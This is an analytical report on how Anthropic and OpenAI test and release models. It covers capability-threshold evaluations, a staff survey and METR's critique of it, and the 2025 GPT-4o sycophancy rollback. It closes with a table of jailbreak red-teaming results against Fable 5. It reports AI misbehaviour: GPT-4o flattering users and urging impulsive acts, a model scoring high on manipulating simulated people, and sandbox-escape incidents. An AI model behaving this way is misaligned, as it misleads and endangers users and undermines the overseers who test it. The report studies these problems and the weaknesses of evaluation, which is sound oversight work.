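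Anthropic published the review and replied that it needed third parties' permission to describe the two other observations, which it considered less concerning than the one it reported. It said it had left out the audit result because the difference was within noise. These explanations are reasonable, but without the review nobody outside the company would have known about the omissions. The review provides limited assurance because Anthropic chose the reviewer, wrote the reviewer's instructions and decided which channels it could read, and because the reviewer was the same model that had served as tester and judge.

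Anthropic responded to the point about thin coverage by saying that some behaviors are too rare for any feasible number of sessions to measure, which it called an inherent limitation of behavioral tests. The arithmetic partly supports this, since a behavior that occurs in one session out of 10,000 has about a 66% chance of not appearing in 4,100 sessions. But the rate depends on the situation, as the login test showed, and people can write scenarios that make a rare behavior more likely, as Anthropic did for sandbox escapes after the summer's incidents.

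## How Anthropic judges whether a model crosses a capability threshold

Anthropic audits how its models behave and also tests the most they can do. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add safeguards or analyze the risk further. Several thresholds concern a model's ability to do AI research. If models could do much of that research, AI might improve so fast that Anthropic's methods for assessing and reducing risk would stop working.

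In early 2026, a model crossed Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The company then had to protect the model against theft to a set standard. It also had to write a case that identified the most pressing risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explained how it had made them acceptable. A higher threshold, AI R&D-5, covered models that dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic expected to need much stronger safeguards for those models but had not worked them out in detail.

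### How a test rules a model out

It is hard to test whether a model could hold a research job for a year, so Anthropic gives it shorter tasks that an entry-level researcher should manage. If the model fails them, the company concludes that it can't do the job and hasn't crossed the threshold. A model that passes may still be unable to do the job, which includes vague assignments lasting weeks, so somebody has to investigate further.

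As models improve, passing a test becomes weaker evidence that a model has crossed the threshold, because more models below the threshold pass too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that staff think there is a 20% chance that a new model has crossed the threshold, and that every model above the threshold passes the test. If half of the models below the threshold also pass, a pass raises the chance to 33%. If 95% of them pass, it raises the chance to only 21%. Researchers call a test saturated when nearly all models pass it.

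For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, a team called Takeoff Intel ran the tests on AI research and wrote up the findings. A second team criticized the report. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then decided whether the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic tested several versions of the model from different stages of training and used the best score among them, which reduced the risk of underrating the model.

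### The tests that Opus 4.6 outgrew

| Task | Pass mark | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 100 times | 190 times, or 427 with experimental tools |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times | 34 times |
| Improving a weaker model's results | 0.9 | 0.975 |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 12 | about 21 to 22 |
| Forecasting, hard version (lower is better) | 5.3 | 5.86 |
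| Writing a compiler, complex tests | 90% | 65.8% |
| Small research projects, average score | 0.6 | 0.612 |

Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests no longer gave useful evidence that the model was below the AI R&D-4 threshold, and planned to drop them. Anthropic named forecasting as the exception in its summary of the first six tasks, although the model also fell well short on the complex compiler tests.

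The person who designed the research projects used their own judgment to set the pass mark. The score is an average, weighted by how good and how relevant Anthropic considers each project. Opus 4.6 passed by 0.012 and its predecessor by 0.004, so slightly different weights could have made either model fail. The code result depended on the choice of scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organizes its work. It more than doubled when Anthropic ran the model in an experimental scaffold. The company took this as a sign that its tools limited the result more than the model did.

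Anthropic has also changed a test threshold. In a biology trial, experts used Opus 4.6 to write a protocol for reconstructing a dangerous virus, and graders counted critical errors out of a possible 18. Anthropic had earlier treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning. After consulting experts, it lowered the figure to 1.8, which it considered closer to what would matter in a real laboratory. The participants averaged 6.6 errors, which is above both thresholds, so the change did not affect the verdict on Opus 4.6. A later model whose users averaged three errors would trigger the warning under the old threshold but not under the new one.

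Under time pressure, the staff also used Opus 4.6 itself to debug the software that tested it and to analyze the results. Anthropic thought the risk was small in this case but warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

### The survey of 16 employees

Because the tests were saturated, Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical employees. The main question was whether better scaffolding and tools could make Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest likelihood respondents could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.

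Of the 16 people surveyed, three thought a replacement was likely with such improvements, two thought it was already possible, and the other eleven thought neither. Anthropic then contacted the five. Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with a yes, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. After these conversations, the company wrote that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the result as 0 of 16.

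One of the five had never directly given the answer that this figure attributes to all of them. Anthropic later told outside reviewers that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may well be true, but it leaves fifteen answers below 50% and one missing answer. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report nevertheless said that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold. Its summary of the survey also left out the original split of eleven, three and two, which the system card had given.

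Anthropic set no cut-off for the survey in advance, which left the two executives with nearly all the discretion. It wrote that it would "broadly expect" a model over the threshold to get many yes answers across most or all of the company's technical fields. Five out of 16 might not have been enough, so the executives could have reached the same decision without the follow-up. If they had promised further testing when a quarter of the staff surveyed said yes, the first round of answers would have required it, but the follow-up would have removed that requirement.

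Whoever chose the participants also influenced the answers. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of the company's models, while this one deliberately included people from general research channels and maintenance roles. Anthropic saw a case for each approach, since heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, but people who have barely used a model can't judge it well. Participants estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. Those estimates were lower than in the earlier surveys, perhaps partly because the participants were different.

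The best defense of the process is that Anthropic would have taken on few new duties if it had decided that Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. The model already had the required protection against theft. Anthropic had also promised to write the required risk case for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that its compliance would not depend on such a subjective judgment. It published the risk case for Opus 4.6 on February 10.

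Anthropic still used the survey in the Risk Report to support its conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low". In the system card, the company had placed Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone" with an unclear margin to the threshold, but in the summary of the Risk Report it called the model "far from" able to automate the work. Both descriptions can be right because the threshold had changed. The system card concerned the work of one entry-level researcher, whereas the Risk Report, written under a new version of the policy, concerned all the activities that research in a field requires. Someone who read only the later description would not learn how close the model had been to the earlier threshold.

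Anthropic had better evidence than the survey. It looked at how staff used Opus 4.6 and found a significant number of real research tasks that the model failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. These failures are direct evidence against *full* automation, at least with the tools of the time. Anthropic described them in one short paragraph, without a count or examples.

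In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with releasing the model under its existing protections but wrote that the system for reaching such decisions "has broken down". He added that every other developer's system was worse.

### METR's objections

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, published its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* in 2026. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low but found the evidence inadequate to establish it.

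METR graded each objection and considered some of the most eye-catching ones minor, including the small sample and the decision to question only the five employees whose answers implied more risk. It was more troubled by the answer options. An employee who saw a 45% chance of a replacement within three months had to tick the same box as one who thought it impossible. Surveying 1,600 people with the same form would not have helped, because even a unanimous result would be compatible with any probability from zero to just under 50%. METR suggested adding an option below 1% or letting people write in a percentage.

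METR also doubted that employees can judge such things accurately. In a trial it published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had slowed them down by 19%. An error in that direction would lead staff to overrate a model, so the trial gives no reason to think that the survey missed a dangerous one, but it does make their answers weak evidence either way. METR was especially skeptical of employees' guesses about what a model they had hardly used could do with better tools.

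The survey's wording may have pushed answers downward. Its title included the safety level at stake, and participants read in its opening line that their answers would be a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. The key question was in a table labeled as covering capabilities that "we don't expect to see". METR rated this a minor problem and recommended neutral wording.

Selective follow-up can distort a result even if nobody applies any pressure. Suppose 30 of 100 employees think a replacement is likely, and one in ten of each group ticks the wrong box by mistake. That gives 34 yes answers, 7 of them mistaken. If the company checks only the yes answers, it will correct those 7 and report 27, but miss the 3 people who wrongly ticked "unlikely". METR had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed its five employees hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

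METR raised two further objections to the argument itself and rated both significant. Anthropic assumed that models would automate AI research before other dangerous fields, such as biology, so it treated AI research as an early indicator for them. METR thought this assumption was likely correct but wanted an argument for it. It also pointed out that AI progress could speed up enormously without full automation. People might still choose the direction of the research while models wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analyzed the results, and the danger would be much the same. A survey about replacing a researcher can't rule out this kind of partial automation.

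METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a risky field of science. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed without the outside evidence.

Anthropic could not have used months of public experience when it made its decision in February. If a model really had crossed the threshold, such evidence would arrive only after people had started using it. METR's agreement therefore supports the verdict on Opus 4.6 much more than it supports the method used to reach it.

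### Anthropic's power over the review

METR began its official review on March 6, a month after the release, when Anthropic sent it a nonpublic supplement to the Risk Report. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14, and published the review on May 8. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could remove sensitive information from METR's review, and METR could tell readers if it did. Anthropic removed nothing. It also had a general power to veto publication, but it allowed a critical review to be published. It had already let METR announce that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if none appeared. Still, readers of a review published on these terms can't tell whether its writers softened anything to avoid a veto.

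METR (2026) published two versions of its review and recommended the original. The original criticized the Risk Report as it stood. The updated version assumed that Anthropic would correct the report by acknowledging the missing answer and restoring the word "modest", since the survey had asked only about modest improvements to the scaffolding. In the updated version, METR no longer objected to how Anthropic presented the evidence. A reader who skipped the footnotes and appendix would not know that the survey result had been wrong.

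METR has since obtained better terms for some of its work. The companies that participated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no right to approve the industry-level publication, though METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

### From replacing a researcher to doubling the pace

METR's tests helped settle the case of Opus 4.6 but were less decisive for Mythos Preview. METR, an outside tester, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives METR's estimate for an early version as at least 16 hours, with a range from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR's tasks were also becoming saturated.

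METR also gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two, according to *METR*, a third-party page of notes on the system card. An experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to find, build and test them. METR's testers also reported that the model judged the quality of ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. Anthropic's staff had made similar complaints about Opus 4.6, which they said lacked "taste". Such shortcomings are good evidence against full automation, because one serious gap is enough to rule it out, but they are much weaker evidence about how much a model speeds up the people who use it.

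Anthropic used firmer language in later system cards. In June, it wrote for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that the model was "well below the capability level of our human engineers" and on the expected trendline, and that METR's testing was consistent with this. It judged Claude Opus 5 "not close to substituting for" its scientists and engineers. In September, it again used "well below" for Mythos 5.1 and called the risk low.

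These summaries compare models with Anthropic's engineers and researchers in general, while AI R&D-4 concerned an entry-level one. A model could match a beginner and still be well below the company's typical engineer. The trendline has a weakness that Anthropic had already described in a biology test for Opus 4.6. It warned that comparing each model with the one before can have a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide the crossing of a threshold. If AI is already speeding up research, the trend gets steeper, and a model can be exactly on it while the danger grows.

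A fixed starting point avoids this problem. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic compared the current pace of progress with the pace before AI began to speed it up, and set the threshold at a doubling, according to SiliconANGLE. This also partly answers METR's objection, since the pace could double without a model replacing anyone. Anthropic judged that the pace had not doubled but was less confident of this than before.

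Anthropic was even less confident in private. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public report with the version that METR was allowed to read. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

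METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

METR had also spent 11 weeks studying the pace of research at Anthropic, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate varied from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

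An estimate that uncertain can't distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the verdict depends on who has the burden of proof. Anthropic should have treated the threshold as crossed in August if it must show that it is below the threshold, whereas "not yet" was correct if someone must show that it is above. The company's tests for Opus 4.6 followed the first principle, at least on paper, because their purpose was to rule the threshold out. Anthropic had also acted on that principle with Claude Opus 4, adding stronger protections when it was no longer comfortable ruling out that the model's knowledge of biological weapons made them necessary. In August it resolved a similar doubt the other way. The low risk makes this less serious, but an early warning is useful only if the company gives it while there is still doubt.

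Outsiders can do little to check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster, which is a sensible concern if the danger is a race. METR had fewer restrictions than in the spring, since it could publish its overall conclusions freely and describe where redactions mattered, but readers still have to trust its account of much of the evidence.

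The system card for Mythos 5.2, which came out four days after that assessment, includes a summary of METR's earlier and more limited testing. METR (2026) found the model substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research but thought it unlikely. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final version. The observations date from September 23, and METR directs readers to the November assessment for its broader view.

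### An inconclusive test of manipulation

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could manipulate people, and the model scored in the range that the company had tied to a capability threshold. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test was saturated and used simulated targets instead of real people.

There are good reasons not to treat every score in the top range as a crossing. A simulated person may give in to arguments that a real one would ignore, and has no friends to consult and no money to lose. If weaker models that pose little danger can also reach the top range, the range was set too low to identify a dangerous one. Counting every such score would also force a company to add safeguards whenever its test was too easy, which might discourage it from writing tests at all.

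However, Anthropic knew the targets were simulated when it chose the test. If Mythos 5.1 had scored low, the company could have cited the result as reassurance, and few readers would have objected that the targets weren't real. A test that counts only when the model does badly can never show that a model has crossed the threshold. Saturation is also a poor reason for comfort, because a model that reaches the top of a scale may be far better than the scale can measure.

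"Inconclusive" fairly describes the evidence, but it doesn't settle what Anthropic should do next. If the test was meant to rule out dangerous manipulation, it failed, and Anthropic should act as though the threshold might have been crossed until it has better evidence. Before each test, it could write down what it would do after a high score and after a low one. It could also run a trial with volunteers, as it does in biology, where it compares people who use the model with people who have only the internet. Volunteers would have to know that someone might try to manipulate them, which would put them on their guard, and researchers could attempt only harmless persuasion. Even so, the trial would show whether success with simulated people carries over to real ones.

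## The April 2025 GPT-4o update: good test results and testers' doubts

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the chatbot sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had no score for sycophancy, unlike Anthropic, which had a score for the manipulation result it set aside. Some of OpenAI's own testers had felt before the launch that something was wrong. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

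OpenAI explained the episode twice. In the first and shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025, it was unusually frank about how it had decided to launch the update.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday the company could see that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

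### How the flattery got in

In the last stage of training, a model writes replies, the developer's software rates them using several reward signals, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. People choose the signals and how much each counts. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, so the ratings probably made the problem worse.

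### What the four checks showed

OpenAI ran four kinds of checks on the combined model. It also has tests for catastrophic risks, but reserves them for models that could be more dangerous.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on math, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Hands-on checks | Experts talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
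| Safety tests | Mostly whether a malicious user could get harmful help, plus topics such as suicide and health | No problem that stopped the launch |
| A/B test | A small share of users get the new model, and OpenAI compares their ratings and usage with other users' | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. A model could pass safety tests designed around malicious users and still flatter well-meaning ones. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Staff were also researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that research was not yet part of the release process.

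OpenAI could have had a test. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

The A/B test was especially poor at catching this fault because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then judged it by the same measure. If people like flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the test, so the test result adds little. The testers' impressions were the only evidence in the table that didn't depend on users' approval or on questions written in advance.

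### The decision to launch

OpenAI says it had to choose between withholding the update because of the testers' subjective doubts and launching it because the evaluations and the A/B test looked good. It launched the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a more specific warning from the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team found the new version too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a channel on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts are compatible if the team discussed the problem there without recording it as a formal test finding.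 The employees were speaking months later, when the outcome of the launch was known, but OpenAI could check their account against the date the channel was created. If they are right, the people who decided to launch had already heard about the sycophancy.

OpenAI does not name the people who made the final decision. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but that does not show that he made the decision.

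One of the favorable results was ambiguous. Users in the A/B test were more likely to return to the new version every day, and by then the product team regarded return visits as an important measure of success. In the fall of 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes. A rise in daily visits could therefore be a bad sign, although the study doesn't show that heavy use caused harm, since lonely people may use the chatbot more.

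OpenAI's decision to roll back to its late-March version has received less attention. OpenAI described that version as more balanced, but Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it to avoid losing gains in math, science and coding. The April version was online for only a few days, whereas GPT-4o remained the default until August. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. The April version alone can't explain most of a pattern that lasted through the spring and summer, so keeping the March version may have mattered more than launching the April one.

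### How choosing the metrics shapes the decision

Whoever chooses the tests for an update can settle whether it launches before anyone sees a result, even when the decision seems to follow from the results alone, as it might have in April 2025. In an invented example, an update raises the share of replies that users rate highly from 70% to 73%, and the share of users who return the next day from 40% to 42%. Launching it looks like the obvious choice. If the company also has a test in which users describe bad business plans, and the share of plans the model praises has risen from 10% to 30%, launching the same model looks reckless.

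People also decide which results can stop a launch. OpenAI treated its safety evaluations as blocking, meaning a model had to meet a set standard before release. It also had tests for deception and for hallucination, where a model states false things as fact, but used them more to track progress than to block launches. An expert tester's feeling that a model was off had no fixed standing. It could be ignored without anyone doing anything, while somebody would have had to grant an exception for a failed safety test to be ignored.

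In April, the rules still did not dictate whether to release the update. The people in charge knew of the doubts, discussed them and could have delayed the update while somebody wrote a test. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, work on sycophancy tests had already begun. OpenAI does not explain in its account why the update could not have waited.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for stopping a launch. Testers' impressions or rough measurements would be enough evidence, even when an A/B test looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on checks more weight and announce small updates along with their known limitations.

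OpenAI kept its promise about sycophancy tests within three months. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in August, gives GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 and its replacement 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the tests scored replies similarly, the model may have learned to avoid what the scoring detects and kept some sycophantic habits that it misses. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media provided some independent support. They found the new model better at recognizing mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

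When GPT-5 came out in August, OpenAI acknowledged that it still had no tests for two related problems: emotional reliance, and conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. It created these tests in October and also ran them on the August version. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), 51% of that version's replies were acceptable on emotional reliance and 27% on mental health, compared with 98% and 93% for an updated model. OpenAI had built the tests from cases that its existing models handled badly, so the low scores exaggerate how often the August version failed in ordinary use. Even so, the company had again released a model with good test scores and a serious weakness that it could not yet measure. It then added both subjects to its standard safety testing.

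Later launches show how OpenAI handles bad test results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) covers a "more conversational" model released in November. The Instant version did slightly worse than its predecessor in offline tests of mental health and emotional reliance. A/B testing suggested that it did slightly better on mental health and slightly worse on emotional reliance, but both results were uncertain. OpenAI launched the model and said it would keep investigating. The company was under pressure to make ChatGPT more appealing. In October, Altman promised a version that behaved more like what people had liked about GPT-4o, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts, and Turley sent staff a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This doesn't prove that the pressure affected the release.

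The clearest case is from August 2026, when the share of messages that broke OpenAI's safety policy in simulated conversations about self-harm rose from 3.3% for the previous ChatGPT model to 9.9% for the new version of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) calls the increase statistically significant. The company launched the model anyway because experiments with real users had shown no increase in bad responses. The document doesn't give a score that would have prevented the launch.

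There are good arguments for that decision. The simulated conversations were deliberately difficult, and the new model still did better on them than the version from May. The experiments also measured harmful replies directly, whereas the A/B test in April 2025 had measured what users liked. But small trials, like Anthropic's audit sessions, can miss rare failures, as OpenAI had warned with GPT-5.1. Dangerous replies could have become more common without the experiments showing it.

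OpenAI has also become less open about sycophancy. Neither the GPT-5.1 document nor the one for August 2026 has a section on it. The company may still run the test, but outsiders can no longer compare the results from one model to the next. In September 2026 some users complained that ChatGPT flattered them as much as ever, but TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* tried five ways of provoking flattery and came to a different conclusion. A published score would be better evidence than the users' complaints or TechRadar's five attempts.

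OpenAI now announces minor changes. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes the release notes for one such change, which describe the responses as easier to read and better paced. The quoted passage mentions no limitations of the new style.

OpenAI made some behavior tests a formal condition of use for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Staff could not use the model widely until it had passed "blocking" alignment evaluations, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI introduced these evaluations as part of its response to the model's hacking ability, so they are weak evidence of whether an unpleasant personality would stop a release. The promise to let testers' doubts block a launch is the hardest to check, because OpenAI publishes system cards only for models it releases.

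### Whether testers' impressions deserve a veto

OpenAI's decision is defensible. Experts who have spent months with one version of a model may dislike any change. If every such reaction could stop a launch, OpenAI would withhold many improvements, and a single influential tester could impose their own taste on hundreds of millions of people. After a failure, people also tend to remember the testers' correct warnings more than their false alarms.

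The reaction to GPT-5 supports this argument. Many users complained that it was cold, although it was less sycophantic and outside experts considered it safer. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) describes how OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, restored it after users protested, and did not retire it until February 2026. If these users had held a veto, they would have blocked a better model. They were not trained testers, but testers can also become attached to a familiar model.

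A record of past impressions could show how much weight they deserve. Suppose OpenAI had notes on 40 earlier versions, with these invented results:

| | Testers had doubts | Testers had no doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Version turned out badly | 3 | 1 |
| Version turned out well | 9 | 27 |

Testers doubted 12 versions and were right about three, so a doubted version has a 25% chance of being bad, compared with 10% for all versions. By the same arithmetic as for a classifier's cut-off, OpenAI should hold back a doubted version if launching a bad one would do more than three times as much harm as delaying a good one. That is probably true if the delay is a few weeks. But if the testers had doubted 27 of the 36 good versions instead of nine, a doubted version would have only a 10% chance of being bad, the same as any other version. The doubts would then provide no information, and OpenAI would be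 right to ignore them.

The testers would have to write their notes separately and before seeing any A/B results. Each note would have to be specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "praises bad ideas", because "slightly off" could fit almost any later failure. The record would also have to include the versions that OpenAI held back, or nobody could count the good versions that testers had stopped. OpenAI could judge the held-back versions by running newer tests on stored copies, as it did in October 2025 with the August version of GPT-5.

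OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year before the rollback, too few for a useful record. But its engineers created many candidates for the April update alone and tried a handful of them on users. If testers assessed every candidate tried on users, OpenAI could have a large enough record within a few years.

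## Who decided how Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5 were released

OpenAI had no rule for how much weight to give its testers' doubts about GPT-4o. Anthropic has a written procedure for catastrophic risks, which gives the final decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. But the procedure has no threshold for hacking, and Anthropic's decisions to withhold Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and to release Claude Fable 5 in June depended heavily on that danger. The US government overrode the company three days after the June release.

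### The decision path

The procedure in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, centers on the Risk Report, an assessment of the company's models that it publishes every three to six months. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Other employees, and usually some trusted outsiders, then look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the officer read the draft and this feedback, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans for training and release can go ahead. The policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between the two.

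After deciding, the two executives must send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. Normally neither body has to agree, but both must approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already create. The officer makes the "judgment calls on policy interpretation", which presumably include whether Anthropic relied on that argument enough to require their approval.

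The process is shorter for a new model released between Risk Reports. Specialists write up their findings and collect feedback, and the officer alone decides how the model changes the last report's conclusions. Anthropic followed this process for both Mythos Preview and Fable 5.

Anthropic must get an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a model above the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The Trust can ask for a review at other times, and since April it has also had the power to approve the reviewers. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report, whereas before July all staff with regular clearance did.

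### What changed about pausing

Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm until it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If it couldn't build them in time, it would have to stop.

Anthropic gave up that promise in version 3.0 of its policy, on February 24, 2026. It argued that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone.

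Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models above the AI research threshold. The first is when it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, in which case Anthropic must match their precautions. Anthropic would rarely have such evidence about other companies' unreleased models, and Anthropic itself judges the evidence. The promise therefore applies mainly when Anthropic would lose little ground by delaying, because it is well ahead or everyone else is being careful too.

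After readers asked what the new version meant for other situations, Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Any company has that freedom, and nobody can use the clarification to hold Anthropic to a pause.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The old promise was therefore weaker than it looked, but Anthropic had to publish a revision, which anyone could criticize, to get out of it. It can now go ahead in the same situation without revising the policy.

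### Withholding Mythos Preview

Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. For the first time, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to check a model's behavior before letting staff use it widely. Staff got access on February 24, the day the new policy took effect. Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In April, Anthropic announced that it would not offer the model to the public. It gave access only to organizations that maintain important software, which would use the model for defensive work under a program called Project Glasswing.

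In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic wrote that its decision not to release the model generally "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy's thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, new weapons of those kinds, misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not hacking. Anthropic judged that catastrophic risk in the areas the policy covers remained low, and that the risk from new chemical and biological weapons would stay low even after a general release.

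Withholding the model was therefore discretionary. In its account of the release decision, Anthropic writes only that "we decided". The officer's formal role was to determine how the model affected the Risk Report, which doesn't establish who made the decision about hacking.

### The evidence for releasing Fable 5

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, it said it hoped to release models of that class once its safeguards were strong enough. On June 9 it judged that they were, and released one model as Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners and as Fable 5 for everyone else. Fable 5's classifiers sent most requests about biology and chemistry, and those about hacking, to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the classifiers broadly enough that they caught many harmless requests, because this let it release the model sooner. It estimated that they would affect fewer than 5% of sessions.

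The hacking safeguards also went beyond the company's rules. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a second document for its legal obligations, does cover hacking and divides models into two tiers. Mythos 5 fell into the lower tier, for models that still need human help with large operations. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it had nevertheless "chosen" to add safeguards because the model did so well on hacking tests.

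It tested the safeguards by having people and software try to jailbreak the model, which means tricking it into giving help the safeguards should block. The worst outcome would be a universal jailbreak, a method that works for most or all hacking tasks.

| Who attacked | What they attacked | What they achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two narrow jailbreaks in about 100,000 attempts |
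| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | None in 2,000 submissions |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | 5% of simple tasks, against 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | A method that exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser, after five days of adapting it |
| The UK's AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | Answers to single harmful questions within hours, and sometimes several steps of an attack after about two more days |

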